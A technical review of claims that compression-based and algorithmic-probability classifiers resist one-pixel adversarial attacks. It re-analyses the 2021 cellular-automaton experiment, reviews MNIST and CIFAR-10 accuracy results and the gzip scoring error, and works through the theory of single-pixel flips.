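| Centre | Blocks in the centre | Cost of new blocks | Cost of differing counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class | A, A, B, D | C: 20 bits | none | 20 bits |
| Second class | A, C, C, D | B: 10 bits | A: log₂ 2 = 1 bit; C: log₂ 1 = 0 bits | 11 bits |

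The second class wins by 9 bits, even though the first centre matches three of the image's four blocks and the second matches only two. This is because the second centre matches the block that takes the most bits to encode, which saves more than the first centre's three matches combined.

This measure ignores where the blocks are, so shuffling them would not change any of its values. It also treats a block that is almost identical to one in the centre as completely new. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues acknowledge this second weakness and define a stronger version, which describes each block using a partner block in the centre. The stronger version requires a table of values for pairs of blocks, and no comprehensive one existed when they wrote.

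### Choosing the centres

In principle, the centre of a class is the image from which all the training images of that class can be described in the fewest total bits. It doesn't have to be a real example. The classifier gives a new image the label of the centre from which that image can be described in the fewest bits.

Finding the best centres is hard. In the 2021 experiment, each centre was a black-and-white image of 16 × 16 pixels, so there were 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues had no gradient to guide the search, so they started with a blank centre and optimised one 8 × 8 quarter at a time, keeping the others fixed. Each quarter still has about 18 quintillion possible patterns, so the program presumably tried only some of them, and the centres may not be the best available.

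The paper's general definition of training sums over the training set, but its formula for the experiment has "test set" instead. This is probably a slip. If it isn't, the classifier was fitted to the same images used to judge it, and its accuracy is overstated.

### Turning a grid into a string

Compressors like gzip read a file as a single sequence of bytes, so a program usually has to feed in the image row by row. In an image 32 pixels wide, this keeps horizontal neighbours together but puts vertical neighbours 32 places apart.

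Some structure survives this. A vertical line becomes a black pixel followed by 31 white ones, over and over, which gzip can encode briefly as a repeat. In a curved stroke, the gap between black pixels changes from row to row, so there are fewer exact repeats. Packing eight black-and-white pixels into each byte makes this worse, because moving a shape one pixel to the right changes nearly all the bytes that contain part of it, and gzip no longer finds a match.

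Zenil and colleagues cite this loss of structure as a reason to use machines that move in two dimensions. BDM keeps the two-dimensional structure only within each block. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi, however, found that scanning images row by row into strings preserved enough regularity in both directions for their compressor to group handwritten digits.

On MNIST digits, accuracy depends heavily on how two pictures are joined before compression. Hurwitz and colleagues tested gzip with NCD and the single nearest neighbour. Accuracy was 27% when they placed one picture's bytes after the other's, and 85% when they added the two pictures together pixel by pixel. Two handwritten sevens rarely contain the same sequences of grey values, so when they are placed end to end, gzip can reuse little of the first to compress the second. But if their strokes overlap, their sum is still a fairly simple picture.

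Adding the pictures together conflicts with the theory, which defines C(xy) as the length of a description from which both files can be recovered. Two pictures cannot be recovered from their sum. Adding also compares each pixel with the one in the same position, as ordinary pixel distances do, so some of the jump from 27% to 85% may come from lining up the pictures rather than from gzip detecting what they share.

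*Few-Shot Non-Parametric Learning with Deep Latent Variable Model* (Jiang, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar problem with compressors based on neural networks. An image joined to a copy of itself had 1.988 times the compressed size of the image alone, so the NCD between the image and itself was 0.988. Averaging the two images instead of joining them solved this, because the average of two identical images is the same image.

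They found that averaging met the conditions for a proper distance on a sample of 100 MNIST digits. But it can't meet them for every image, because the average of a picture and its negative is uniform grey, which compresses to almost nothing. The distance between the two would then be below zero, making the picture closer to its negative than to itself.

### Fixed costs in small files

The gzip format normally adds 18 bytes to the compressed data for a header and checksums. That is a lot compared with the 128 bytes of a 32 × 32 black-and-white image, though it hardly matters for a book.

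In the NCD formula, the fixed cost cancels out in the top line but stays in the bottom one. This shrinks all the distances, though not equally, and it can even change the result. Return to the close case in which C(xy) is 85 bytes, and suppose that 18 bytes of every compressed size are overhead:

| | Distance to y (the 7) | Distance to z (the 1) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| With overhead | 25/64 = 0.391 | 24/62 = 0.387 | 1 |
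| Without overhead | 25/46 = 0.543 | 24/44 = 0.545 | 7 |

The image and the examples are the same in both rows, but a property of the file format decides the label.

Overhead can also make a "compressed" file larger than the original. Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff (2024), in *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification*, found that the compressor lzma increased the size of short news items by 7% on average. A classifier using lzma still did about as well as one using gzip. A large fixed overhead therefore needn't make a classifier inaccurate, but it makes the compressed size a poor estimate of complexity.

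Compressed size is also measured in whole bytes, which is so coarse that many pairs of small files have exactly the same distance, and the program must break ties by an arbitrary rule. CTM avoids headers and measures in fractions of a bit, which is an advantage for tiny images.

### Accuracy on handwritten digits

Cilibrasi and Vitanyi's first image test used 30 handwritten digits, ten each of 4, 5 and 6. Each picture was 128 × 128 pixels, stored as a text file with one character for black and another for white. Their program grouped the pictures by NCD without using any labels, and put 28 of the 30 in the right group.

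The grouping was less accurate with all ten digits. They then described each picture by 80 NCD values and trained a support vector machine, a conventional classifier, on these values. It recognised 85% of digits, while the best systems at the time scored in the upper nineties. Because the support vector machine made the final decision, this result shows that NCD values contain useful information about digits, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of NCD with nearest neighbours.

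The 2026 survey by Hurwitz and colleagues has the most recent comparison on MNIST. They tried several compressors, distances and ways of joining pictures, and compared the best result with the best of three conventional methods that work on raw pixels: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, and nearest neighbour by straight-line distance.

| Labelled training images | Best compression-based method | Best conventional method |
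|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.4% | 43.2% |
| 50 | 65.6% | 68.4% |
| 100 | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| 1,000 | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| 60,000 (full set) | 38.5% | 96.9% |

The two methods perform similarly with up to 1,000 training images. The compression column somewhat overstates that method's performance, because it reports the best result from many more combinations. The result is still respectable for a method that does no training.

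With the full training set, NCD would have needed 60,000 compressions for every test image, so Hurwitz and colleagues ran only the method with one model per class. That method was 38.5% accurate, far below what NCD achieved with 1,000 images. They explain that a dictionary built from thousands of digits represented the class no better than a single example did.

They don't list the plain nearest-neighbour method separately, but the 96.9% is almost certainly its result, since linear classifiers on raw pixels usually reach only about 92% on MNIST. If so, measuring straight-line distance between pixels is both more accurate and much faster than any compression-based method they could practically run on the full set. A comparison of robustness should include it. It uses nearest neighbours, as NCD does, but no compression, so it can help to show whether any advantage comes from compression or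 from nearest neighbours.

### Learned compressors and colour photographs

Jiang and colleagues tested whether better compressors would help. Their learned compressors use a variational autoencoder, a neural network that summarises an image in hidden numbers and estimates the probability of each pixel value from them. A coding program turns those probabilities into a compressed file. The researchers trained the network on unlabelled images from the same collection and used labels only for the nearest-neighbour classification.

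The table shows the accuracy of classifiers that use NCD and 100 labelled examples per class, tested on 1,000 images. FashionMNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing. BB-ANS and Bit-Swap are the learned compressors.

| Compressor | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 86.1% | 81.7% | 31.3% |
| lzma | 87.4% | 80.6% | 31.4% |
| PNG | 86.8% | 74.8% | 32.2% |
| WebP | 86.4% | 69.9% | 33.3% |
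| Bit-Swap | 93.2% | 84.3% | 36.9% |
| BB-ANS | 93.6% | 84.5% | 40.2% |

The best compressor classified fewer than half of the colour photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly, where guessing would get 10% right. The standard network that Salvatore and colleagues examined got 94.78% right, though such networks usually learn from 50,000 labelled images rather than 1,000.

Jiang and colleagues also compared methods that had the same number of labels. With five labels per class, BB-ANS reached 35.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an ordinary convolutional network reached 23.4%. With 50 per class, BB-ANS reached 37.4% and a larger network called VGG reached 42.6%. Unlike the compressor, these networks had not learned from unlabelled images. A fairer comparison is with networks that can use both labelled and unlabelled images, the best of which reached 64.3% with 50 labels per class.

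Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, which is only about 40% for the best of these compressors on CIFAR-10, so compression could offer only a limited defence. The most accurate compression-based classifier in the table also gets its compressed sizes from a neural network, so an attack on that network might change the label. Even if a gzip classifier resisted attacks, this one wouldn't necessarily do so.

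These comparisons don't include the algorithmic-probability classifier. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues measured its accuracy on patterns from cellular automata and similar systems, but they don't report how well it recognises handwritten digits. They used MNIST in the same paper only to test whether BDM values could help train neural networks on damaged images.

### Does better compression mean better classification?

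In theory, a better compressor should classify more accurately, since a perfect one would turn NCD into the ideal distance. Jiang and colleagues found some support for this. Across their compressors and three image collections, fewer bits per pixel went with higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.96. But this correlation pools all three collections, so part of it may reflect that CIFAR-10 is harder both to compress and to classify.

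One exception was on CIFAR-10, where placing images one after the other used fewer bits than averaging them but gave much lower accuracy, 23.5% against 36.9% for BB-ANS.

The 2024 experiments by Hurwitz and colleagues are stronger evidence that better compression doesn't always mean better classification, though they cover only text. The researchers turned a small language model into a compressor by using its predictions of the next word fragment. On two collections of texts, it shrank files to about 25% of their original size, while gzip shrank them to 79% and 82%. Yet with NCD and nearest neighbours, the language model classified more accurately than gzip on the first collection and less accurately on the second. On a third collection, the two were about equally accurate.

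This can happen partly because NCD depends on the differences between compressed sizes, and a better compressor may not reduce all the sizes in proportion. In the first example, C(x), C(y) and C(xy) were 60, 64 and 80 bytes, for a distance of 0.313. Suppose a better compressor reduces them to 50, 52 and 75. Every file is smaller, but the distance rises to 25/52 = 0.481 because the new compressor saves less on the joined file. Language models may have this weakness because two unrelated texts placed end to end look unlike anything in their training data.

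Better compression seems to improve accuracy slightly when the method stays the same. In the 2026 survey, raising zstandard's compression level improved accuracy in 82 of 110 combinations, by 1.6 percentage points on average. The evidence therefore doesn't support choosing a classifier by its compression rate alone, or assuming that a closer estimate of Kolmogorov complexity will improve image recognition.

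### The error in the gzip text results

Much of the recent interest in these methods comes from a 2023 paper by Zhiying Jiang and others, *"Low-Resource" Text Classification*. It reported that gzip with nearest neighbours could compete with large neural networks and beat them on some datasets. The programmer Ken Schutte then found that the code had counted ties in the method's favour.

The paper used the two nearest neighbours. If they have different labels, there is no majority, so a classifier has to pick one label. The code instead counted the answer as correct if either label was right. The other methods in the comparison had only one guess.

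The effect was large on AG News, a collection with 7,600 test headlines in four categories. The method was clearly right on 6,003 of them. Another 1,253 were ties, and in 1,117 of these one of the two labels was correct. Counting all 1,117 as successes gives the published accuracy of 93.7%. Choosing between the tied labels at random would get about half of them right, which would lower the accuracy to 86.3% and move the method from third to eleventh place among the 14 compared. Using ten neighbours and a sensible rule for ties gives 90.0%, so gzip works on this task but isn't among the best methods.

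The scoring error doesn't count against NCD itself, but it raises a question about the 2022 image results, because Jiang and colleagues also used two neighbours for MNIST and FashionMNIST. Their paper describes a majority vote, which can't settle a disagreement between two neighbours. Hurwitz and colleagues tested gzip on MNIST with the same number of labelled images but a single neighbour, which rules out tied votes, and reached 85%. That is close to the 86.1% Jiang and colleagues reported, so any inflation in the gzip result is probably small. The learned compressors' results on MNIST and FashionMNIST have no comparable check.

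## What did the experiment behind the claim measure?

The 2021 claim rests on one test. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues flipped every pixel of 1,375 small computer-generated images, one at a time. The flips changed their compression-based classifier's label far less often than the neural network's. But the published totals don't show how many images contained a vulnerable pixel, so we can't tell from them which classifier an attacker could fool on more images. Robustness is also fairly easy to achieve on this task, even for a program that only counts how often each image breaks a rule.

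### Elementary cellular automata

The images came from elementary cellular automata, which are simple programs that draw a picture row by row. Every cell is either white (0) or black (1). The colour of a new cell depends only on three cells in the row above: the one directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so a rule is just a list of eight outcomes, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. This is rule 110:

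| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule's number, 110, is the bottom row, 01101110, read as binary. Suppose the first row of a picture is 00010011, and its two ends count as neighbours. The third cell has 001 above it, so it becomes 1. The fifth has 100 above it, so it stays 0. Doing this for all eight cells gives 00110111, and applying the rule again gives 01111101.

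Hernández-Orozco and colleagues used rule 110, which can in principle carry out any computation, and ten randomly chosen rules: 11, 32, 88, 129, 156, 167, 173, 215, 236 and 237. Each image started from a random row of 32 cells and was 32 rows high. The classifier had to identify the rule that generated it. There were 25 training images per rule (275 in total), another 275 images for validation, and 125 test images per rule (1,375 in total).

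This differs from recognising a cat or a handwritten digit because the correct answer has an exact definition that fits in eight bits. The pictures also show every step, so anyone can work out the rule from what appears beneath each combination of three cells. *Reconstructing cellular automata rules from observations at nonconsecutive times* (2020) describes working out a rule as an interesting problem when the observed rows are more than one step apart, unlike those in the 2021 images.

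### The two classifiers

The algorithmic-probability classifier had one 16 × 16 centre for each rule. The researchers searched for these centres greedily, one quarter at a time, without revising earlier quarters. Their theory favours trying simple candidates first, but they did not expect that to speed up the search much here because they had picked the rules and starting rows at random.

The classifier labelled 98.1% of the test images correctly, making about 26 errors. On the training images it made two errors out of 275. The reference to the "test set" in the paper's training formula looks like a slip, because the same wording appears in the formula for a later experiment, where the paper restates a definition it had given for the training set. Only the code could show whether it is.

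For comparison, the researchers adapted a network from *Cellular Automaton Neural Network Classification*, a 2018 post by Thales Fernandes on the online forum Wolfram Community. They describe their version as having 16 convolutional layers with a 2 × 3 kernel, a pooling layer that produces 16 numbers, and 11 linear layers instead of the original's 256. They almost certainly mean 16 filters in a single convolutional layer and 11 outputs, one for each rule. (The original would then have had one output for each of the 256 elementary rules.) If so, the whole network has about 300 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the networks in most studies of pixel attacks.

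The shape of the filters suits the task well because a patch two cells high and three wide contains the three cells that determine an outcome and the cell where that outcome appears. *Reconstructing cellular automata rules from observations at nonconsecutive times* explains that a network can represent an automaton's rule if its filters match the area the rule uses. The three cells have eight possible combinations, each with two possible outcomes, so there are 16 patterns, the same as the number of filters.

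The researchers also trained four "naive" networks that made no use of this knowledge:

| Classifier | Test accuracy | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four naive networks | 38.9% to 40.4% | 95.6% to 100% |
| Fernandes's network | 98.8% | 99.63% |
| Algorithmic-probability classifier | 98.1% | 99.27% |

The naive networks largely memorised the training images. They are a weak comparison because the paper describes them as stacks of linear layers, and a stack of purely linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can. The pixel test did not include them.

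The gap between the other two classifiers is only nine or ten images, too small to show that either is more accurate. Other work also suggests that small convolutional networks can handle this kind of task. In *Supervised and unsupervised learning with numerical computation for the Wolfram cellular automata* (2025), a network with two convolutional layers reliably identified automaton rules, but the share of black cells in the starting row varied by rule, which may have given the network an extra clue.

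The paper describes Fernandes's network inconsistently. It calls the network "built expressly for the purpose" when comparing accuracy, but "designed without a specific purpose in mind" when comparing robustness. The first description is right, which affects how far the result generalises. The same design was only 18.5% accurate in a second task, identifying an automaton's starting row from a 12 × 4 image.

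### Flipping every pixel

In the pixel test, the program flipped one pixel of a test image, classified the altered image, and recorded a vulnerability if the label had changed. It repeated this for each of the 1,024 pixels in all 1,375 images, which made 1,408,000 altered images for each classifier.

| | Algorithmic-probability classifier | Fernandes's network |
|---|---|---|
| Flips that changed the label | 15,125 | 190,850 |
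| Average per image | 11 | 138.88 |
| Share of all flips | 1% | 13.56% |

Trying every flip is a strength of the experiment, because no other attack that changes exactly one pixel could have found more. Su and colleagues had to search for vulnerable pixels in colour photographs and could have missed some. Trying every flip also avoids the problem of gradient attacks failing against a classifier that has no useful gradient.

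The totals seem more likely to have been calculated by multiplying rounded averages, although according to the paper the averages came from dividing the totals. The total of 15,125 is exactly 11 × 1,375, and a real count has only about a one in 1,375 chance of being an exact multiple of the number of images. The other total, 190,850, is exactly 138.8 × 1,375, so dividing it by 1,375 gives 138.80, not 138.88. The difference between the network and the classifier is large either way. If 11 is a rounded figure, the classifier's true average could be anywhere from 10.5 to 11.5, and the network's rate would still be between 12 and 13 times as high.

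### Vulnerable pixels and vulnerable images

The vulnerable-pixel rate is the chance that flipping a random pixel changes the label. But an attacker chooses which pixel to flip, so one vulnerable pixel is enough to change an image's label, and finding another 137 in the same image doesn't help.

Comparing the classifiers under attack requires knowing how the vulnerable pixels were distributed among the images, but the paper gives only totals and averages. Each image has 1,024 pixels, so the compression-based classifier's 15,125 vulnerable pixels could all be in 15 images or be spread across all 1,375, with 11 in each. The neural network's 190,850 would need at least 187 images but could also be spread across all of them.

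The test also counted any change of label as a vulnerability, even if the classifier had already mislabelled the image, so a change that corrected a mistake would count. The algorithmic-probability classifier mislabelled about 26 images, which contain more than enough pixels for all 15,125 of its vulnerabilities to lie in them. The network mislabelled only 16 or 17, so most of its vulnerabilities must lie in images that it had labelled correctly.

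These limits give the following ranges for robust accuracy against a one-pixel attack:

| | Algorithmic-probability classifier | Fernandes's network |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest images that could be vulnerable | 15 | 187 |
| Highest possible robust accuracy | 98.1% | 86.4% |
| Most images that could be vulnerable | 1,375 | 1,375 |
| Lowest possible robust accuracy | 0% | 0% |

The ranges of possible robust accuracy overlap almost completely, so they don't determine which model ranks higher. If the compression-based classifier had 11 vulnerable pixels in every image and the network's were all in 187 images, robust accuracy would be 86.4% for the network and 0% for the classifier. In the opposite case, it would be 98.1% for the classifier and 0% for the network.

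A classifier can have a low vulnerable-pixel rate and still offer little protection. Suppose each pixel in a 1,024-pixel image independently had a 1.07% chance of being vulnerable, which is the classifier's rate before rounding. The chance that the image had no vulnerable pixels would be 0.9893^1024, or about one in 60,000. The attacker would therefore succeed on practically every image, even though 99% of random flips would fail.

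Vulnerable pixels in real images are probably not independent. They are likely to cluster in images with thin margins, and images with wide margins may have none. With this clustering, the classifier could well have high robust accuracy, and it seems more likely than not to beat this particular network, but that is a guess about how the vulnerable pixels are distributed. The researchers could have settled the question by reporting the share of test images that the classifier labelled correctly and that had no vulnerable pixel. They must have had the data to calculate it, since their program checked every pixel of every image.

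The published rate is the right measure for random damage, such as a faulty sensor that flips one pixel. On these images, the algorithmic-probability classifier was clearly more stable than the neural network. The abstract's phrase "greater resilience to random attacks" fits the measurement better than its later claim of robustness to adversarial attacks.

### What the test left out

The result concerns one network, trained on 275 unaltered images with no defence against pixel changes. The paper gives a single vulnerability count for it, with no measure of how it varies across training runs. Retraining the same design from different starting weights could produce an equally accurate network with a different number of vulnerable pixels.

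Hernández-Orozco and colleagues accept that a neural network could become more robust, and claim only that algorithmic classification is robust without special effort. They also present the approach as having "a new set of strengths and weaknesses", suited to tasks where the aim is to find the process that generated the data. Automaton images fit that description unusually well, but photographs do not, because nobody knows a short rule that generates all pictures of cats, for example.

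No test flipped more than one pixel at a time. A classifier can resist most single-pixel flips and still fail often when two pixels are flipped, for instance if most of its margins are slightly too wide for one flip to overcome. A 32 × 32 image has 523,776 possible pairs of pixels, so checking every pair would have taken about 500 times as much work as checking every pixel, but checking only a sample of images or searching for pairs that cause errors would have been feasible.

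The paper's experiment that comes closest to testing several changes used no images. The researchers estimated two hidden numbers in a pair of differential equations after flipping bits in the data. The estimates held up when four or five of every 16 bits were wrong. The paper calls this "equivalent to the pixel attacks for discrete objects", but the flips were random, the task was not classification, and there was no neural network for comparison.

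The pixel test also lacked a control to isolate the effect of algorithmic complexity. The researchers could have kept the same kind of centres and measured nearness differently, say by counting differing pixels or using a purely statistical measure. They made such a comparison elsewhere in the paper, in a task about networks of on-off switches. A classifier using BDM was about 70% accurate, and the same classifier using entropy was 37.66% accurate. That is reasonable evidence that BDM helped with accuracy on that task. Without a similar comparison for the pixel test, its result can't be credited to BDM in particular.

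### Where handwritten digits come in

The researchers used the MNIST digits only in a separate experiment on training neural networks with damaged data. They did not test pixel attacks on real images.

The researchers turned the digits into pure black and white, then damaged 40% of the training images by shuffling 30% of the pixels in each. A damaged digit is usually harder to describe briefly than an intact one, so they used BDM to decide how much each image should count during training. Images in the simpler half of their class got a weight of 2, the most complex got 0.01, and the rest got 0.5. The researchers chose these weights by trying several options on a validation set and reporting the best.

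Networks trained with the weights were more accurate than those trained without them, including on undamaged test images, and the benefit tended to grow with network depth. Using complexity estimates to filter out bad training data is sensible, but the experiment included only neural networks, did not attack them after training, and did not test the algorithmic-probability classifier.

### Replication

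Nearly six years after the paper came out, nobody seems to have published a replication of its pixel test, or a test of the same classifier on natural images or against several pixel flips. The paper therefore still contains the only direct measurement of this classifier's resistance to pixel changes.

Anyone repeating the test could generate equivalent automaton images in seconds from the eleven rules listed in the paper. The data statement doesn't link to the original images, only to a collection of handwriting from NIST. Rebuilding the classifier would take more guesswork, because the main text doesn't give the block size used for BDM in this experiment or the number of candidates the search tried for each quarter.

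An independent replication would also be useful, because the results so far come from a single team with an interest in the method. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues disclose as a conflict of interest that three of the six researchers, including Zenil, worked for the company Oxford Immune Algorithmics. This is not a reason to dismiss the results.

### A rival explanation: counting broken rules

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues attribute the low rate to algorithmic information theory, because a flip changes an image's information content only slightly and so should rarely change which centre is nearest. A simpler explanation is that this task offers a lot of repeated evidence, so the answer of any classifier that adds it all up will be hard to change. This second explanation is this report's own and is based on calculation, not an experiment.

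If the ends of each row count as neighbours, a picture with 32 rows of 32 cells contains 31 × 32 = 992 updates, each consisting of a new cell and the three cells above it. A program could check every update against each of the eleven rules, count how many updates break each rule, and choose the rule with the fewest violations. It could work out the rules from the training images instead of being given them in advance.

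On an unaltered image, the true rule has no broken updates. Flipping a pixel affects at most four updates: the one that produced the pixel, and the three in the next row that use it. The true rule's count can therefore rise by at most four, and a rival's count can fall by at most four. If the closest rival starts with *M* broken updates, then after *k* flips the true rule has at most 4*k* and the rival has at least *M* − 4*k*. The label can't change as long as

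*M* > 8*k*

Suppose a rival rule differs from the true rule in only one of its eight outcomes, and all eight combinations of cells are equally common in the image. Then 992/8 = 124 updates violate the rival rule. Since 124 is more than 8 × 15, no set of 15 flips can make the rival fit the image better than the true rule. This guarantee covers every attack of that size, including adaptive ones, and requires no estimate of complexity.

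In real automaton pictures, the combinations are not equally common, so the guarantee varies a great deal. Three of the rules in the experiment show how much:

| True rule | Close rival | Updates that break the rival | Flips the counter is sure to withstand against that rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 236, when 000 occurs once in the top row | 237 | 31 | 3 |
| 32, typical image | 236 | about 21 | 2 |
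| 237, typical image | 236 | about 4 | 0 |

Rules 236 and 237 differ only in the cell they produce below three white cells. Rule 236 leaves the middle cell white, so the trio reappears in every later row and provides new evidence against rule 237 each time. Rule 237 turns the middle cell black, which removes the trio after one step, so the only evidence against rule 236 is in the first update. A random starting row of 32 cells has four white trios on average. If it has only one, flipping that trio's middle cell is enough to leave the two rules tied.

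Rule 32 has a similar weakness. It differs from rule 236 only in turning every black cell white instead of keeping it black. Pictures generated by rule 32 soon become entirely white, so the black cells needed to tell the two rules apart appear only in the first few rows.

The counter would therefore have some vulnerable images too, but its weak points are easy to predict and come from the pictures rather than from how the program measures similarity. About 7% of random starting rows contain no white trio, and from those rows rules 236 and 237 draw the same picture, so any classifier can only guess between them. About 17 of the 250 test images for these two rules should be ambiguous in this way, and any classifier would make eight or nine errors on them on average. Those could be a third of the algorithmic-probability classifier's errors and half of the network's.

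One could object that the counter is itself a compression-based classifier. A program could store an image as its top row, the number of a rule, and a list of the cells that break the rule. Each exception would take about 10 bits, since it could occur in any of 992 places. The rule with the fewest exceptions would give the shortest file, so choosing the rule with the shortest file would give the same label as choosing the one with the fewest broken updates.

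The objection is correct, but the counter is also a small convolutional network. Sixteen 2 × 3 filters can each detect one of the 16 possible updates, a pooling layer can count how often each occurs, and a final layer can add up the counts of those that break each rule. Fernandes's network has a very similar structure. The same program can count as a compressor or as a neural network, so neither label explains its robustness. It is robust because it combines hundreds of pieces of evidence and limits how much any one pixel can affect the total.

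The actual network may have been so much more fragile because of its type of pooling, which the paper doesn't specify. If the pooling layer adds up or averages the filters' outputs, one unusual update among 992 makes little difference. If it takes the maximum, its output shows only whether a pattern occurs anywhere in the image. Rule 110, for example, never puts a black cell beneath three black ones. A single flip can create that pattern, and with maximum pooling one occurrence would count as much as a hundred. Even with averaging, a few large weights could have made the network fragile. It was trained only to label unaltered images correctly, which didn't require giving each kind of update a moderate weight.

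Something similar may explain some of the algorithmic-probability classifier's stability. It adds up values for many small blocks, and a given block adds the same amount to the total for every centre that lacks it. So if a flip turns one block that appears in none of the eleven centres into another such block, all eleven totals change equally and the label stays the same. This effect depends on matching blocks and adding up the results, so it would still occur if the block values came from a measure other than algorithmic complexity.

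## Does theory say that a compressor should ignore a one-pixel change?

Theory limits the effect of a one-pixel change but doesn't rule it out. An ideal compressor would need only about 10 extra bits, plus a constant, to describe a 32 × 32 black-and-white image after one pixel flips. That limits how much the image's distance to any class centre can change. But the classes in the 2021 experiment are closer together than this limit, so it doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same. The measures people use in practice are less predictable than the ideal one, and the effect of a flip on them depends on which pixel changes.

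### What one pixel costs to describe

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues argue that flipping one pixel changes an image's information only slightly, so it probably won't move the image much further from its class's centre.

The first half of this argument is easy to make exact. Take the shortest program that produces image *x* from centre *c*, and add the instruction "flip pixel number *i*". If the image has *n* pixels, it takes log₂ *n* bits to say which one, and the rest of the instruction has a fixed length. The same instruction also undoes the flip. So, writing *x′* for the altered image,

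*|K(x′|c) − K(x|c)| ≤ log₂ n + constant*

For 1,024 pixels, log₂ *n* is 10. *Sensitivity of string compressors and repetitiveness measures* (Akagi, Funakoshi and Inenaga, 2021) uses the same reasoning for text, where the added instruction must also specify the new character. For a colour image of the same size, specifying the new colour could take another 24 bits, for a total of 34.

The label depends on how the distance to the image's own centre compares with the distances to the other centres, but the 2021 argument covers only the first. In the worst case, the flip moves the image 10 bits away from its own centre and 10 bits towards another. The label is certain to hold only if the margin is more than 20 bits plus twice the constant. With five flips, identifying the changed pixels takes about 43 bits, so the margin would have to be more than 86 bits.

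### The classes are only eight bits apart

A figure in the same paper undermines the guarantee. When explaining why training was hard, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues note that the algorithmic difference between any two of their automata is small, "within 8-bits". Correcting a wrong rule means listing eight outcomes, which takes 8 bits.

This limits the margin to at most 8 bits, ignoring constants, but the guarantee requires 20. Given the right rule, an ideal compressor needs 32 bits for a typical image, to record its random starting row. It needs at most 8 more if it is given a wrong rule.

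The label may well survive anyway, because the cost of the flip usually appears on both sides:

| | Described from the right centre | Described from a wrong centre |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 32 bits | 40 bits |
| Image with one flipped pixel | 42 bits | 50 bits |

Both descriptions grow by 10 bits, so the margin stays at 8 bits. This is a better argument for robustness than the one in the paper, since it would work even if describing a flip took many bits, as long as it took the same number from every centre. It fails if the altered image has a shorter description under the rival rule. That can happen with rules 236 and 237, which differ in only one of their eight outcomes. Specifying which outcome to change takes 3 bits, so the margin between those two classes is at most about 3 bits. With numbers this small, the neglected constants could also be larger than the margins.

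Changing one pixel can also add more than a little information. Zenil, Kiani and colleagues (2017), in *An Algorithmic Information Calculus for Causal Discovery and Reprogramming Systems*, compare flips in orderly and random strings. A very short program can print "01" 35 times. If the 24th digit flips, the program must be noticeably longer, because it has to print "01" eleven times, then "00", then "01" 23 times. In a random string of the same length, a flip hardly changes the program's length, because the program already had to list every digit.

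Automaton pictures are so orderly that the starting row and the rule number, 40 bits in all, describe the entire picture. Recording one flipped pixel takes 10 more bits, which makes the description a quarter longer. A photograph contains far more detail that no short program could reproduce, so a flip would lengthen its description by a much smaller fraction. The theory therefore supports resistance to a one-pixel change less strongly for the 2021 classifier on its own test images than it might for an ideal classifier on photographs, if the photographs also had wide margins.

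### Which flips matter to the 2021 classifier

The classifier used coarse conditional BDM instead of K. BDM adds up complexity estimates for small blocks, so the 10-bit limit doesn't apply. But its formula is simple enough to show exactly which flips are dangerous.

Assume that the blocks don't overlap. A flip then turns one block, *a*, into another block, *b*, and leaves the rest alone. If *b* is in no centre, as most new blocks will be, it costs the same for every class, and the label changes only if losing *a* matters. The margin between the image's own class and a rival can shrink in three ways:

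- The flip destroys the image's only copy of *a*, and the image's own centre contains *a* but the rival's doesn't. The rival no longer has to pay for *a*, so the margin shrinks by CTM(*a*).
- The flip creates the image's first copy of *b*, and the rival's centre contains *b* but the image's own centre doesn't. The margin shrinks by CTM(*b*).
- The flip changes how often a block occurs. This usually matters much less. For a block that a centre lacks, going from ten copies to nine saves only 0.15 bits. For a block that the centre contains, the cost can jump between zero and a few bits when the two counts start or stop being equal.

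The invented example from the discussion of BDM shows the first effect. The image consists of blocks A, A, B and C. The CTM values are 7 bits for A, 10 for B and 20 for C. The first centre contains A, A, B and D, and the second contains A, C, C and D. Suppose that a flip turns one of the image's blocks into E, a block that neither centre contains and whose CTM value is 22 bits.

| Change to the image | Distance to first centre | Distance to second centre | Label |
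|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 bits | 11 bits | Second |
| One A becomes E | 42 bits | 32 bits | Second |
| B becomes E | 42 bits | 23 bits | Second |
| C becomes E | 22 bits | 33 bits | First |

E adds 22 bits to both distances whenever it appears. The label changes only when the flip removes C, the one block with a long code that the second centre has and the first lacks. The value of E doesn't affect this, so flipping any pixel in C would change the label if it produced a block that neither centre contains.

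An attacker who knows the centres would therefore first list the blocks that occur once in the image and are in its own class's centre but not in a rival's. If the CTM value of one of these blocks exceeds the margin, flipping almost any of its pixels should change the label. The attacker would then look for blocks that are one pixel away from a block found only in the rival's centre. With several flips, the attacker could destroy several key blocks.

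This also implies that vulnerable pixels should often fill whole blocks, a prediction that remains untested. If they always filled whole 4 × 4 blocks, the reported average of 11 vulnerable pixels per image would mean that at least three images in ten had none.

### The block size

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues don't state the block size. The plausible sizes are 2 × 2 and 4 × 4, because the CTM table is nearly complete only up to 4 × 4, and 3 × 3 blocks don't fit evenly into a 32 × 32 image or a 16 × 16 centre. 4 × 4 seems more likely, since a 2 × 2 block is too narrow to contain a new cell and all three cells that determine it.

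With 4 × 4 blocks, each centre has 16 blocks, so the eleven centres contain at most 176 of the 65,536 possible patterns. If flips produced patterns at random, only about three of an image's 1,024 flips would create a block that any centre contains. Real flips don't produce random patterns, and some simple blocks are probably in many centres, but the count shows why most new blocks should raise every distance alike.

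With 2 × 2 blocks, only 16 patterns are possible. Most would already be in both the image and the centres, so a typical flip would only change the counts.

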